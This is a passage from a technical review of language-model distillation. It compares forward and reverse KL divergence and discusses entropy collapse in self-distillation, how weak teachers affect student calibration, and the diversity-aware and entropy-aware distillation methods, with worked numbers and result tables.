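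Each of these 12 results comes from a single run. The low-precision arithmetic also prevented some parameters that control logit size from changing, so the runs can't test the entropy identity itself.

A student can lose more entropy with each round of self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra information, such as a correct solution. That information makes the teacher more certain, the student learns that certainty, and the next version of the teacher starts from that student. In a chemistry test with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, entropy collapsed with reverse KL but stayed stable with a Jensen-Shannon divergence halfway between forward and reverse KL. Even with that divergence, entropy collapsed when the teacher changed as fast as the student.

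### Entropy, diversity and calibration

A student can match its teacher's average entropy, write varied text or be well calibrated without doing the other two. Asked for the capital of Australia, it might answer "Sydney", "It's Sydney" or "The capital is Sydney" with equal probability. Its wording is varied and its first token has high entropy, but it is certain of a wrong answer. Accuracy is separate from all three properties. When Xu and colleagues shrank a teacher's confidence almost to 50%, the teacher still preferred the same answers, but its probabilities no longer matched how often those answers were correct.

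The entropy identity helps explain how a weak teacher can make a student poorly calibrated. A model's entropy is the log loss it would have if its own probabilities were correct. At an optimum of forward KL, the student's entropy equals its log loss on the teacher's labels, so its uncertainty is right on average if those labels are right. But if there are two possible answers and the student copies a teacher that gives the wrong one a probability of 0.98, the student's entropy is 0.10 while its log loss on the correct answer is 3.91.

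Adding entropy helps only where the teacher is overconfident. In the example with questions A and B, forward KL raised the student's entropy above the teacher's only on A. If "yes" is right half the time on both kinds of question, the teacher is overconfident on A, and the student's excess log loss is 0.02, compared with the teacher's 0.42. If the teacher's probabilities are correct on both, the same student has an excess loss of 0.23 and the teacher has none.

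*Distilling What Matters* includes a theorem that an overconfident student, meaning one more certain than its teacher, moves towards the teacher's entropy, and calls this calibration. The proof uses only the fact that each direction of KL is smallest when student and teacher agree. If a strong student gives its answers 90% probability and is right 90% of the time, moving it towards a weak teacher that gives them 60% would worsen its calibration.

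### Calibration after distillation

A student that only roughly matches its teacher may not inherit the teacher's calibration. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that training with forward KL passes on accuracy but not necessarily calibration, because a student can rank answers in the same order as its teacher but assign them the wrong probabilities.

Yao and colleagues measured calibration in students that learned from weak teachers with forward KL. The task was to predict which of two responses people would find more harmless. Larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. As the teacher's size increased, the student's calibration error first fell and then rose. They attribute this to a possible trade-off between the teacher's own calibration and how closely the student matches it.

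When students trained for longer, their accuracy and calibration error both fell towards the weak teacher's. In the Pythia family, that teacher had 70 million parameters, an accuracy of 92.45% and a calibration error of 0.049, the lowest of the Pythia models. Imitating the teacher improved the students' calibration because the teacher, which had trained on true labels, was itself well calibrated.

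There is limited evidence on how the direction of the divergence affects the student's uncertainty. Gu and colleagues found lower calibration errors with reverse KL on two classification tests, but the extra loss term in their method may explain part of that. In *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, Luong, Tran and Chen found that reverse KL made students more confident than even their teacher. They did not measure how often predictions at each level of confidence were right, so this doesn't show that the students were miscalibrated. The log-loss comparison by Busbridge and colleagues favours forward KL for accurate probabilities, but the teacher was larger than the students.

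Calibrating the teacher before distillation may help. *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that a teacher's calibration error predicts its student's accuracy better than the teacher's own accuracy does. But calibration alone doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a teacher gives 98% probability to answers that are right 80% of the time, lowering them all to 80% calibrates it, yet it still gives 80% to a wrong answer in a fifth of cases.

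### When the teacher can see the answer

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied calibration in self-distillation. They asked models to state their confidence after each answer, then trained them with two existing methods, SDFT and SDPO. The table shows the average stated confidence as a percentage, followed in parentheses by how far it exceeds accuracy.

| Model and task | Before training | SDFT | SDPO |
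|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | 89.7 (58.7) | 97.2 (48.1) | 93.5 (12.9) |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | 97.1 (32.4) | 99.6 (32.0) | 97.3 (31.1) |
| Olmo 3 7B, science | 83.1 (49.3) | 88.2 (43.0) | 94.9 (31.9) |
| Olmo 3 7B, tool use | 91.1 (36.7) | 98.1 (30.5) | 98.5 (30.5) |

The students' overconfidence shrank in all eight cases, although Zhang and colleagues argue that distillation makes it worse. Stated confidence rose in every case, but accuracy rose more. The students were still badly overconfident after training.

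Their explanation is that the teacher is given information such as the correct solution, so its near-certainty is justified, while the student learns that certainty without having the information. If the teacher always states a confidence near 100%, the student matches it best by doing the same, under both forward and reverse KL.

We can learn little from these results about the effect of the divergence's direction. Zhang and colleagues describe both methods as using reverse KL, but Zucchet and Linderman report that the SDFT code uses forward KL. In the SDPO setup they followed, the default was the Jensen-Shannon divergence, halfway between forward and reverse KL.

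Zhang and colleagues' remedy changes the target but keeps the same divergence. The student answers each question several times, a program checks the answers, and the share that are correct replaces the confidence stated in both the student's text and the teacher's extra information. With this change, average confidence ranged from 11.8 points below accuracy to 22.7 points above it, and it was closer to accuracy in all eight cases than with the original methods. The improvement depends on knowing which answers are correct, and people with only a weak teacher may not know that.

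### Removing reverse KL's extra push

Reverse KL gives the student an extra push to raise q, its probability for the chosen answer, because the formula multiplies the mismatch among the other answers by 1 − q. Luong, Tran and Chen's diversity-aware version replaces 1 − q with a constant, usually 0.5 or 1, so raising q no longer reduces the weight on that mismatch. In their experiments, the chosen answer is the next token in the training text.

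In the earlier example, where the student has to give B and C equal probabilities, reverse KL raises the probability of A from the teacher's 0.60 to 0.83. The student's entropy is then 0.58, below the teacher's 0.72. The diversity-aware version keeps A at 0.60, as forward KL does, which gives an entropy of 0.95.

In the language model experiments, the new version improved the quality of the students' text more clearly than its diversity. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct, one measure of diversity, was 0.755 with forward KL, 0.600 with reverse KL and 0.622 with the new version. The new version therefore recovered only about a seventh of the diversity lost between forward and reverse KL. A second measure, based on how much the outputs overlap, was almost the same for forward and reverse KL and slightly better with the new version.

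The method still trains the student to match the teacher's probability for the chosen token. If the teacher gives a wrong token a probability of 0.98, the student's target is also 0.98. Removing the extra push can stop the student from becoming more certain than its teacher, but it doesn't correct a teacher that is too certain.

### Adding forward KL where the teacher is unsure

*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* combines forward and reverse divergence. Jin, Min and colleagues found that 18.5% of an 8-billion-parameter teacher's tokens on competition maths had an entropy of at least 1, but only 6.8% of its student's did after reverse-KL training. They argue that many such tokens are points where a solution could validly continue in several ways.

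Their method uses reverse KL on every token the student writes, and adds forward KL on the roughly 15–20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8. The added term covers only the teacher's 16 most likely tokens, to keep the student from learning the teacher's long tail of unlikely ones. The table shows the gains over ordinary on-policy distillation with reverse KL, averaged over six maths tests.

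| Student | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Gain in problems solved at least once in eight tries (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 1.80 | 5.05 |

The gains were larger when the students had eight tries, which fits the idea that they explored more varied solutions. But more than two-thirds of the 5.05-point gain comes from three tests with only 30 or 40 problems each.

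An entropy bonus rewards the student for being uncertain anywhere. It kept the 1.7-billion-parameter student's entropy at about the same level during training as the entropy-aware method did. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the student's average accuracy was 68.7% with the entropy-aware method, 67.8% with plain reverse KL and 66.9% with the bonus. The entropy-aware student also matched the teacher more closely where the teacher was unsure. Where the student is uncertain seems to matter more than how uncertain it is overall. When Jin, Min and colleagues instead added forward KL to a random 20% of tokens, accuracy was 67.3%.

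The threshold of 0.8 excludes some real uncertainty. A teacher split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so the method never adds forward KL when the choice is between two options. The teacher that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 also falls below the threshold.

Lowering the threshold would include these cases, but no threshold can pick out confident mistakes. If a teacher gives one answer 0.98 and two others 0.01 each, its entropy is 0.11 whether the favoured answer is right or wrong. The method therefore applies plain reverse KL to both confident mistakes and confident correct answers. A student may still be slow to learn a mistake, as in ErrOPD, because its own probability of making it is very low.

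A weak teacher can also be uncertain when its student strongly favours the correct answer. Suppose the teacher divides its probability evenly among Sydney, Melbourne and Canberra as the capital of Australia, while the student gives nearly all of its probability to Canberra. The teacher's entropy is 1.10, so the method adds forward KL, which pulls the student towards giving each city a third.
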